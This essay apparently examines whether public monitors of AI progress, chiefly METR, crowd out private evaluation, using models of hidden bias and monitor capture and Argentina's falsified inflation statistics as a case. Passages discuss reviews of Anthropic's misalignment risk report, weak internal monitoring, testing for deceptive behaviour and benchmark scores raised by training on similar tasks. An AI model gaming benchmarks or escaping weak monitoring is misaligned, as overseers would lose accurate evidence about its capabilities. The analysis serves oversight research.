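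OpenAI's September report contains another measurement of this kind. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training work it analyzed fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. A regulator who wants to slow AI down by restricting the most dangerous models would need to know that most of the computing power moved to other models, but OpenAI could sell its products just as well without publishing this.

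Anthropic has a further reason to measure its overall acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's safety policy sets a threshold of AI progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's estimate of the speedup, based on the company's capability index, was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the public estimate can't show whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. More precise private evidence could, which makes it more valuable than it would be if METR had estimated 1.2 or 5.

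METR's estimate also depended on Anthropic's own data, including employee surveys and performance data on unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). If Anthropic stopped collecting these data because METR had published an estimate, METR couldn't produce the next one. Private and public investigation are therefore complements as much as substitutes when the assessor relies on the developer's records.

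An assessor can also give a developer reason to investigate more carefully. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a staff survey on the use of AI provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people have trouble answering such surveys accurately. A rough survey may be good enough for managing a research department, but it won't persuade a critical reviewer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

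Developers also save work by borrowing public methods. OpenAI sorted its agents' work with a classification that Epoch AI had published, and Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Each company also has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) includes the company's version alongside data on how researchers spend their time. In these cases, public work seems to have made private measurement easier. It may also have made the companies' errors more alike, since any weakness in Epoch AI's methods now affects both.

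Developers seem least likely to repeat the slow, expensive parts of METR's work, such as timing people as they complete tasks. OpenAI groups its tasks by how long a person would take, but it estimates those times instead of measuring them. A developer that trusts METR's timings has little commercial reason to pay for its own.

### States

Governments investigate AI to protect national security, write rules and plan for changes in the economy. Britain's AI Security Institute still runs its own tests of AI's cyber skills even though METR publishes a general trend. A security agency needs to know whether a particular model can break into the systems it defends, which the agency can't learn from a doubling time for software tasks.

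Even governments that run their own tests get some of their information from METR. Besides working with British and European officials, METR belongs to a consortium at the US standards agency NIST and to a Californian cybersecurity task force. In a progress report, METR (2025) said that each of its main lines of work would directly inform how governments track risk and how companies manage it.

Salaries are probably not the main obstacle to a second opinion. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June. If each review took about half a year of one expert's time, as the one at Anthropic did, a government would need between four and five full-time experts to review all four companies twice a year. Any rich country could pay them, but it would also have to find them and persuade the companies to give them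 access.

The states most exposed to crowding out may be those that could afford an institute but haven't opened one. In the constant-cost example with α = 0.5, if all the other parties have evaluation teams, the gain from having one falls quickly as the monitor improves. This gain is net of the cost of each unit of precision, but not of any standing cost.

| Public precision τ | Net gain from having a team |
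|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.01 |

A team with a standing cost of 0.1 is clearly worth opening when τ is 1 or 2, but not when it is 3. The private precision that each party buys falls more gradually over this range, from 8 units to 4. A finance ministry might therefore reject a proposal for a new institute because of a public estimate that would only have led an existing institute to do less. Although these numbers are illustrative, counting only closures could understate the effect for this reason.

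Most countries have little or no AI evaluation to give up. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. These countries clearly gain from the panel's report, which the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, described as independent science "available to every government".

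Even these governments have questions they can't answer with a global estimate. The panel points out that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that safeguards may not suit local ways of using AI. For example, a scam in East Africa might use mobile money platforms and local languages. A figure for progress on English-language software tasks gives almost no evidence about whether a model would help with such a scam.

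The panel suggests setting up national and regional safety institutes and lending technical experts to regulators, so it isn't recommending that governments rely on its reports alone. This advice could encourage investigation if governments pay as much attention to it as to the panel's figures on AI progress.

### How one growth rate spread

Journalists, investors and independent analysts all use METR's trend, and often lose some of its meaning when they repeat it. METR first estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and later about every four. The first rate reached governments through the International AI Safety Report 2026, which, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, attributed it to a study of certain software engineering tasks.

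The UN panel's executive summary gave doubling times of four and seven months for the length of certain software tasks and credited both to "one study". On the day of publication, Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reported that AI's "task complexity is doubling every four to seven months". UN News (2026) likewise wrote that the complexity of the tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every few months.

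Task length was now described as complexity, and the limitation to certain software tasks had disappeared. Neither news article named METR. A reader who saw the safety report, the UN report and the Reuters story could easily think that three groups had reached similar conclusions. If each estimate had a precision of 4 and their errors were unrelated, their combined precision would be 12. Because they share one source, it would still be 4. In the constant-cost example, parties would buy 2 units of private precision at τ = 4 but none at τ = 12, so mistaking repeated reports of one estimate for independent confirmation could end private investigation that was still worth doing.

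In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks. They extrapolated from METR's seven-month doubling time to predict that agents could reliably do a full day of expert work by 2028 and a full year of it by 2034.

Such a forecast depends heavily on which doubling time the investor uses. Going from a day's work to a year's takes about eight doublings, which is nearly five years at seven months each but less than two and a half years at the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. An investor with an independent estimate might have noticed the change sooner. Sequoia may have one it hasn't disclosed, since investment firms have good reason to keep such research secret. Its use of METR's trend therefore doesn't prove that it relies on METR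 alone.

### What independent analysts still do

METR's figures have prompted a good deal of analysis, most of it without new measurements. The essay *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* used METR's revised data to calculate that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It used this to support a median forecast of three years until artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

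METR's assessment of Anthropic had a similar effect in November. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it "updated many towards shorter timelines" (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the redacted evidence, used the published figure to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers.

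Her calculation begins with the observation that capabilities improve through both better methods and more computing power. If overall progress has doubled without faster growth in computing power, methods must be improving at more than twice their old rate, perhaps 2 to 3 times. But finding better methods also takes computing power, for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the contribution of labour grows with its square root:

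speed-up in methods = (speed-up in labour)^0.5

Squaring 2 and 3 gives a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Cotra raised this to about 10, because researchers find the easiest improvements first and then need more labour to keep up the faster pace. Anthropic's staff have informally put the speed-up at around 12.

Analysts disagree about how much AI would have to speed up labour to double overall progress. Anthropic estimated that AI would need to help its staff roughly ten times as much as it did at the time. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research took this to mean about a fortyfold speed-up in labour and argued that about fivefold would be enough. It put the figure implied by another group's model at around eightfold.

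In the equation above, the labour speed-up depends heavily on the exponent. If methods speed up 2.5 times, an exponent of 0.5 implies a labour speed-up of about 6 times, while an exponent of 0.25 implies about 39. Analysts would need data on how Anthropic's research responds to extra labour and extra experiments to settle which exponent is right. METR's figure led to more analysis in this case, but only people with access to the company's records can answer the central question.

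Some of this work also comes from the monitor's own staff. Cotra works at METR, as does Thomas Kwa, who estimated researchers' speed-up from a figure published by Anthropic. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had. Such disagreement is useful, but two analysts at the same monitor provide less protection than two separate organisations would.

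Collecting new data is much more expensive. One of METR's tasks, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, took programmers about eight hours, according to Understanding AI. If an analyst timed three people on each of 20 tasks of that length, at $100 an hour, the human work alone would cost $48,000. If each task took a 40-hour working week, it would cost $240,000.

Repeating METR's method becomes more expensive as AI improves because the tasks have to get longer. This would reduce private investigation even if no monitor published anything. In the constant-cost example with τ = 1, raising the cost per unit of private precision from 0.01 to 0.04 cuts the amount acquired from 8 units to 3.

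METR reported in its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February that its randomized trial of how much AI speeds up software developers had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or left out work they expected AI to speed up, so the raw results probably understated the speedup. An independent researcher repeating the trial would face the same problem.

Independent measurement hasn't disappeared, however. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from the group's own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. Epoch AI had also found an acceleration of 90% in its index from April 2024, compared with 40% from October 2024 for METR's time horizons. The two measures show that the size and date of the acceleration depend on what is being measured. Epoch AI is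 itself a monitor, though, and its survival doesn't show that analysts without an institution behind them still have the resources to make new measurements.

### Citing, stopping and never starting

Readers can't tell from a list of citations whether someone used a published figure alongside private research, instead of it, or because private research was never possible.

| Behaviour | Own investigation before the monitor | Own investigation afterwards | Example in AI |
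|---|---|---|---|
| Citing | Yes | Yes | Anthropic |
| Stopping | Yes | Less or none | No documented case found |
| Never starting | No | No | Most governments |

Anthropic was still investigating AI progress itself when it cited METR's public assessment. *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. It then argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. One of Anthropic's internal experiments compared Claude's choice of the next research step with a human researcher's. Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

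Reuters repeated the UN panel's figure, but a news agency wouldn't normally time programmers on software tasks, so METR didn't displace any such work there. Displacement is harder to detect among people who would have started investigating if the monitor hadn't existed. A government that dropped its plans for an institute looks the same as one that never had any, unless a record of the plans survives.

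### How to detect crowding out

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI monitors reduce private investigation. Researchers would need to count independent estimates before and after a monitor began publishing, and to know how many people work on evaluation and how much their employers spend on it. Developers and governments would have to report staff and spending separately for each subject, because an evaluator who stops measuring software skills may start measuring biological risks.

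Researchers would also have to decide what counts as an independent estimate. The calculations by ErnestScribbler, Cotra, Kwa and Redwood Research did not involve timing new people on new tasks, whereas Epoch AI's test of models on its own work produced new data. If researchers simply counted publications, the calculations would make private investigation appear to be thriving. If recalculations increased while new measurements declined, the monitor might be discouraging the work needed to check its data, even as it encouraged more calculation.

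Even a fall in new measurements could have other causes. Longer tasks cost more, as the 40-hour tasks showed. Monitors also compete for staff, and METR said in its winter progress report that it was investing heavily in hiring. If an independent laboratory closes because its two best researchers have joined METR, private investigation declines even though no one has relied on METR's estimates. Conversely, growing interest in AI could hide crowding out, since total spending might rise even if the monitor had discouraged some of it.

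In the spring of 2026, METR had trouble measuring the strongest models, so public estimates became less precise for the models people cared about most. This offers one possible test of crowding out. If METR had been crowding out private investigation of software skills, some of that work should have returned before the November update, and it should have grown faster than work on subjects METR doesn't cover. If it didn't return, METR could still have crowded it out, because teams that have closed may not reopen when public measurements get worse, and longer tasks had made new measurements more expensive by then.

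There are only a handful of leading developers and government institutes, so a statistical comparison is unlikely to be conclusive. Researchers could learn more by asking evaluators which studies they considered and dropped, then checking the answers against budget requests, job advertisements and grant applications from the time. These records would be especially useful for studying governments, where a rejected proposal may be the only evidence of an institute that was never created because a public estimate made it seem unnecessary.

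## What happens when the monitor is wrong

The monitor in the examples so far makes random errors, too high in one report and too low in the next. A real monitor can also be wrong in the same direction every time. If the professionals METR hires took twice as long on its tasks as the people they represent, every time horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and adding more tasks wouldn't help. A hidden bias is an error in one direction that readers don't know about, and it can occur without anyone distorting anything on purpose.

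### How much of a mistake reaches decisions

Pass-through is the share of a hidden bias that ends up in the average decision. The parties' private errors cancel out in that average, but everyone sees the same public estimate, so its bias doesn't cancel. Pass-through therefore equals the weight on the public estimate from the earlier formula:

pass-through = τ / (τ + (1 − α)x)

A more precise monitor raises this share because readers rely on it more and acquire less private precision to weigh against it. The table uses the earlier examples with α = 0.5, in which private precision starts at 10.

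| Public precision τ | Pass-through, constant cost | Pass-through, rising cost | Pass-through if private precision had stayed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Suppose AI is advancing at three times its earlier rate, but the monitor's method gives 2 on average. With constant costs, developers plan on average for a rate of 2.8 at τ = 1, 2.4 at τ = 3 and 2.0 at τ = 5. If they had all kept up their research, they would still have planned for only 2.5 at τ = 5, because they trust the monitor and want to match one another. Crowding out therefore doubles the error at τ = 5, from 0.5 to 1, and quadruples the harm from the bias if harm grows with the square of the error, as it does in the model.

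A fairly small bias can cancel the reduction in loss that the monitor provides. In the beauty contest, a monitor with precision τ = 5 cut the total loss from 0.15 to 0.10. A hidden bias of 0.32, which is smaller than the monitor's typical random error of 0.45, would bring the loss back to 0.15. For any τ up to 5, the gain disappears once the bias reaches about 71% of the typical random error. Nobody reading a single report would find an error of that size suspicious.

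### Who would notice

To find a hidden bias, someone has to compare the public estimate with estimates that don't depend on it. Suppose that ten investigators pool their results and look at the gap between their average and the monitor's figure. If all the errors are unrelated, the standard error of the gap (its typical size when there is no bias) is

√( 1/τ + 1/(10x) )

The first term comes from the monitor's random error and the second from the investigators'. Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance, and a bias of that size would produce such a gap about half the time. The results for the constant-cost example are as follows.

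| Public precision τ | Private precision x | Standard error of the gap | Bias of two standard errors | Shift in the average decision from that bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.01 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 0.57 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 4.9 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 1.7 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 0 | Nothing to compare | No limit | No limit |

As the monitor becomes more precise, a bias is at first easier to detect because there is less random error to mask it. Detection is easiest at about τ = 4.1, then becomes much harder within a narrow range. But the shift in decisions that could easily go unnoticed grows throughout the last column, because pass-through keeps rising. If every investigator had kept 10 units of private precision, that shift would never have exceeded 0.46.

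These figures overstate the investigators' precision because they assume pooled results, whereas investigators in the model keep their results to themselves. An investigator working alone at τ = 4.5 would face a standard error of 1.1, about twice the pooled figure. Four years of comparisons would halve the standard error if the monitor repeats the same bias each year and its random errors are unrelated from year to year, but the private teams would have to stay open that long.

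### A monitor that depends on the work it displaces

Some monitors compile other people's research, as the UN panel does. Suppose that such a monitor starts with one unit of precision of its own and gains half a unit for every unit that each private party has:

τ = 1 + 0.5x

Before the monitor starts publishing, the parties have 10 units each, so it expects to reach a precision of 6. But if the parties could count on a public estimate that good, they would do no research, and the monitor would have little to compile. Combining the monitor's formula with the parties' own rule, x = 10 − 2τ, gives x = 4 and τ = 3. The monitor ends up half as precise as it expected, and each party has a total precision of 7, down from 10 without a monitor.

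That outcome requires the parties to foresee how good the report will be. If they instead set each year's budget by the precision of the last report, the system never settles. Everyone stops after a report with a precision of 6, so the next one has a precision of 1. Everyone then returns and buys 8 units, the following report reaches 5, and everyone stops again. If there are standing costs, some teams might not return at all.

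The total of 7 also assumes that the monitor's errors are unrelated to those of the studies it compiles. That is roughly true if each study is a tiny part of the report. If the report compiles only a few studies, a developer that combines it with its own results counts some of the same evidence twice and overestimates how much it knows.

A monitor can depend on private investigation, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 20, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions. They used only Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, though mainly because its models weren't capable enough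 to do such harm. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review but didn't remove anything from it. Examples in the internal report, which the public couldn't see, made Jurkovic and colleagues think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But a reviewer who has only the developer's report can't find a dangerous behaviour that the developer never recorded, even if they can find gaps in the argument.

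The same dependence appears in METR's assessments of new models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged that the model was roughly on trend, with a small amount of supporting evidence from Anthropic. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran only a few tests itself. It relied mainly on its own earlier findings about trends and on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

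These judgments may be right, but METR has to assume its trend is accurate to call a model "on trend", so any bias in its older measurements would carry over into its assessment of the new model. If Anthropic's staff use METR's trend to interpret their own results, their evidence will tend to agree with METR's because it relies on the same trend.

### How accurate is the time horizon?

Outsiders have checked METR's time horizon more than most estimates of AI progress. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and it soon influenced people well beyond AI research. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that the *New York Times* called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire". They add that the time horizon chart helped start the campaign for a slowdown, whose supporters included Yoshua Bengio and the US senator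 Bernie Sanders.

METR warns first about random error. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is three and a half doublings above the bottom, or two years of progress at METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months. Writing for METR, one of the method's main developers had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66.

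The intervals are so wide because METR had few tasks of the right length. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in the original set took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of which came from cybersecurity contests. The essay also pointed out that the subjects of the tasks were public, so a company could raise its score, even unintentionally, by training on similar tasks.

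In April 2026, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* made a similar complaint about the larger set of 228 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that took people less than four minutes, so those tasks gave almost no information about how long a task the model could manage. A METR employee agreed that the model's true horizon was beyond what METR could measure accurately. The paper also wrongly claimed that METR had never tested models inside the coding tools that programmers use. Readers pointed out that METR had done so and had found no significant difference.

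More tasks would narrow the intervals but wouldn't remove a bias in the human times. Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that those times are too long. METR had about three successful human attempts per task, many of them by people from its staff's professional network. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most could not expect to win. In one comparison on METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired. METR says openly that its times describe someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, but readers will miss the bias if they take the time horizon to mean the time an experienced employee would need.

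Witkin also objected that METR's intervals ignore the uncertainty in the human times, and expected that including it would make the intervals enormous. ErnestScribbler later included it, and the intervals widened by only 14%. Random timing errors largely cancel out over many tasks, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

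The doubling time is much more reliable, since it changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If METR overstates all task lengths by the same factor, the horizons are wrong but the doubling time is still right. The doubling time would be wrong only if the bias grew or shrank with the length of the task. For example, if the best horizon rises from one hour to 16 in 16 months, it doubles every four months. But if METR's "16-hour" tasks really take eight hours and its one-hour tasks are timed correctly, the horizon has doubled only three times, or once every 5.3 months.

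METR's estimates of how long tasks take people could be wrong in either direction. Witkin thought that experts might save much more time on the long tasks than on the short ones, in which case the long tasks look longer than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, pointed out that most of the longer tasks had no human timings, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

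Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, found a problem with METR's scale. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks, and estimated how difficult each task was for AI instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's did. They didn't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

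METR has revised its estimates several times. At the start of 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and *METR Time Horizons* notes that the estimated pace of progress became much faster. On March 3 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. METR acknowledged in its winter progress report that even the expanded set was nearly exhausted by then. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues extended the range again, but METR had often only estimated how long the added tasks take humans, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the update's more open-ended tasks and said much more work was needed.

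A monitor that publishes its data and corrects its errors is probably about as good as its readers could hope for. Still, most of the outside checks reused METR's timings, so they couldn't directly reveal a bias in those timings. In reply to the April critique, one METR researcher said collecting the existing timings had taken several researcher-years, and METR still hadn't covered every task.

The sharpest challenge to how people read METR's chart came from companies' internal data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI's success on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, horizons on METR's scale were 33 times as long as the one Naam derived from OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

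This doesn't prove that METR mismeasured anything. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, whereas researchers give AI messy jobs, some of which may be impossible. Naam also had to estimate METR's figure for some models from the Epoch Capabilities Index. But a company that used the time horizon to plan how much research to hand over to AI would be badly wrong, and it could discover this only from records of its own work. An outside analyst who had stopped investigating would have had nothing to compare with METR's chart until OpenAI and Google chose to publish their figures.

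### Several estimates from one source

Many private estimates can survive and still fail to reveal a bias if their producers adjust them to match the monitor. If each of the ten investigators at τ = 3 reuses enough of the monitor's method to inherit 80% of its error, a hidden bias of 2 opens a gap of only 0.4 between the private estimates and the public one. If the rest of each study's error is as large as before, a bias has to reach about 2.0 to stand out, instead of 1.2. If the parties believe that the studies are independent, pass-through rises from 0.6 to 0.92, because most of the bias now also reaches decisions through their own research.

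For example, a government shutdown stopped the US Bureau of Labor Statistics from publishing its monthly jobs report from October 1 to November 12, 2025. Investors and officials turned to private sources, especially ADP, which processes payrolls for millions of workers. On the first day of the shutdown, ADP reported that private employers had cut 32,000 jobs in September.

ADP has its own data, but every year it adjusts its estimates to match an official count of jobs based on unemployment insurance records. The latest adjustment had just lowered the September figure by 43,000, and without it ADP would have reported a small gain. ADP's figures were useful during the gap because it observes hiring and firing directly, but they were less useful for checking the official level of employment, since an error in the official count would have entered them too. The longer an interruption lasts, the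 older the official count that a private estimate relies on.

Many estimates of AI progress depend on METR's. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes how experts have used METR's chart to forecast future capabilities, study the reliability of AI and work out its economic effects. A bias in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans would affect all of this work, even though the conclusions can differ widely enough to look independent. OpenAI's records of its agents' work are closer to a separate measurement, because OpenAI collected them from its own researchers' tasks.

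Forecasts based on the same trend can also go wrong together. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the best model's time horizon at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that METR's long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up, and gave only a 20% chance to a figure above about 40. Less than two months later, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. In November, METR put the strongest models at about a working week, near the top of her range. Anyone else who had started from the long-run trend would also have predicted too low a figure.

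Cotra's low forecast doesn't show that METR's trend was biased. Progress may have sped up after January, which would have surprised even forecasters who did their own research. Researchers could test how much a shared source matters by recording which sources each forecaster used and comparing the errors of those who had measured something themselves with the errors of those who had extended someone else's trend.

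## What happens when the monitor is captured

A monitor is captured when parties who gain from a particular assessment control or influence the monitor. The resulting bias serves those parties, whereas an honest mistake may serve nobody. For example, a government might want low inflation figures, or an AI company might want an assessment that keeps the company below a safety threshold.

The gain from the bias depends on how far it shifts the average decision, so it is largest when few people check. Whoever profits from the bias therefore has a reason to make checking harder, for example by fining private investigators or refusing them data. The better the monitor was before its capture, the less pressure it takes to end private investigation. In the constant-cost example with α = 0.5, private investigation stops once a unit of precision costs 0.25/τ². From a starting value of 0.01, that cost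 has to rise 25-fold at τ = 1, but only 2.8-fold at τ = 3 and 1.6-fold at τ = 4.

### Argentina's inflation figures

Argentina's government falsified its inflation statistics for almost nine years. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) describes the case in detail. Annual inflation reached 12.3% in 2005, and during 2006 the government pressed the staff of the national statistics office, INDEC, to reveal which shops they took prices from, to give less weight to goods whose prices were rising quickly, and to count controlled prices even when the shops didn't have the goods.

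In February 2007 Argentina's government took over INDEC, the national statistics office. The government fired Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the consumer price index, and replaced her with an assistant to the secretary of commerce. Reported monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February and kept falling. INDEC's employees told the public what had happened. The office stopped publishing several detailed series and announced changes in method that it never explained.

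Other people soon began to measure inflation. In March 2008 a website started publishing an index based on the online prices of large retailers, which put inflation at three times the official rate. (Cavallo helped create the academic project behind this index, so he had a personal interest in this account.) Bevacqua led a think tank that applied INDEC's old method to prices in Buenos Aires. Several provincial statistics offices kept publishing their own figures, although the national government pressed them to stop. These sources used different data and methods but gave similar inflation rates, which averaged about ten percentage points a year above the official rate.

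The government then put pressure on the private estimators. In February 2011 it asked consultants to hand over their methods, and most refused. In March it fined some of them 500,000 pesos. A judge rejected the fines in May, and opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, began publishing an average of the private estimates. In September the government threatened the consultants with criminal charges if they kept publishing.

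The manipulation continued after it was exposed. *The Economist* dropped the official figures in 2012, and the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013. A new official index in January 2014 matched the private ones at first but diverged again within months. INDEC suspended the official index only in December 2015, after the opposition had won the presidency. Bevacqua returned as technical director, said in January 2016 that a new index would take eight months, and lost her job again in February.

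### How Argentines read the official figure

In December 2012, Cavallo and colleagues ran an online survey experiment with 3,138 people. They told most respondents that inflation over the past year had been about 10%, 20% or 30%, according to either an official or an unofficial source, and then asked what they thought it had really been. All six figures were real. For instance, INDEC's consumer price index showed about 10%, while its wage growth figures, which local economists used as a rough guide to inflation, showed about 30%.

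| Figure the respondent saw | Average answer if the source was official | Average answer if the source was unofficial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

People who saw no figure answered 28.3% on average. An official figure of 10% had almost the same effect as an unofficial figure of 20%, and an official 20% had about the same effect as an unofficial 30%. Respondents used the official figures but treated them as if they were about ten points too low, which was roughly the true gap.

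About 61% of the respondents had a college degree, compared with 16% of Argentines, and far fewer had voted for the president. Weighting the answers to match the population gave similar results. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Ricardo Reis pointed out that almost any number an interviewer mentions will pull answers towards it, and that the data could also fit other kinds of correction, such as multiplying the official figure. But the inflation expectations of households outside the experiment also moved away from the official rate after 2007 and towards the unofficial ones.

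Capture may also have damaged trust in honest estimates. Raising the unofficial figure from 10% to 20% increased the average answer by 2.5 points, while raising it from 20% to 30% increased it by 5.9. Cavallo and colleagues suggest that after years of falsely low statistics, people had come to doubt any low figure, whoever published it. They had no experiment from before 2007 for comparison, and Reis suggested instead that people guard more against high inflation because it costs them more. If the first explanation is right, people will tend to doubt an honest private estimate when it agrees with a captured monitor.

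### Suspected and hidden capture

The Argentines corrected for the bias because they knew about it. Stefan Nagel, another commentator on the paper, contrasted their case with Ecuador's, where a software bug distorted the official inflation figures for several months. Carrillo and Emran found that this error substantially affected people's expectations. People in Ecuador had less reason to be suspicious, since nobody had fired the head of the price team there.

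The earlier model can show what suspicion does to private investigation. If readers know the exact size of a bias, they subtract it and lose nothing. If they suspect a bias but don't know its size or direction, the monitor's estimate is worth less to them. Its effective precision is

1 / (1/τ + v)

where v is the variance of the bias they suspect. The table starts from the constant-cost example at τ = 5, where readers who trust the monitor do no research of their own.

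| Typical size of the suspected bias | Effective public precision | Private precision | Share of the bias that reaches the average decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 8.3 | 0.17 |

A suspected bias of 0.5, about the size of the monitor's ordinary random error at this precision (0.45), is enough to restore more than half of the original 10 units of research. Someone who captures a monitor therefore gains most by keeping the bias small and the monitor's reputation intact, and Argentina's government did neither.

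The recovery depends on the cost of checking. Suppose readers suspect a bias of 1, but each unit of private precision now costs 25 times as much because the people who hold the data won't share it. Readers then acquire only 0.3 units instead of 8.3, and 83% of the bias still reaches the average decision. They keep planning around a figure they distrust because they have little other information.

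Whoever captures a monitor can also profit from a figure that nobody believes. Argentina had about $50 billion of debt whose payments rose with official inflation. Nagel calculated that understating inflation by ten points saved the government about $5 billion a year in principal and $500 million in interest. According to Cavallo and colleagues, the government's own pension funds held most of this debt. The government also had to pay much higher interest on new loans, so its net gain was probably smaller. But private indexes couldn't protect the bondholders, because their contracts named the official one. An AI law that took effect when a named monitor reported a certain rate of progress would have the same weakness. It wouldn't apply if the reported rate was below that threshold, even if everyone knew the figure was too low.

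### Whether outsiders could check AI as Argentines checked prices

Anyone in Argentina could walk into a shop and write down the prices. Outsiders can check released AI models in much the same way, by paying for access and testing them, so someone would probably notice if a monitor badly understated what the models could do.

Unreleased models differ from released ones because the developer decides who sees them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, says that checks on the finished version could not have caught some recent incidents. Outsiders also cannot directly observe the speed of research inside a company. They can guess at it from the models that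 come out, but only months later and without knowing how much of the improvement came from AI.

Argentina also had people who knew how to do the work. Bevacqua could rebuild the old index because she had run it, and the provinces had their own price collectors. The AI field has such people too, including former employees of the companies and government institutes. But Bevacqua could collect prices again to replace the data she had lost, while an evaluator who leaves an AI company can no longer read its records.

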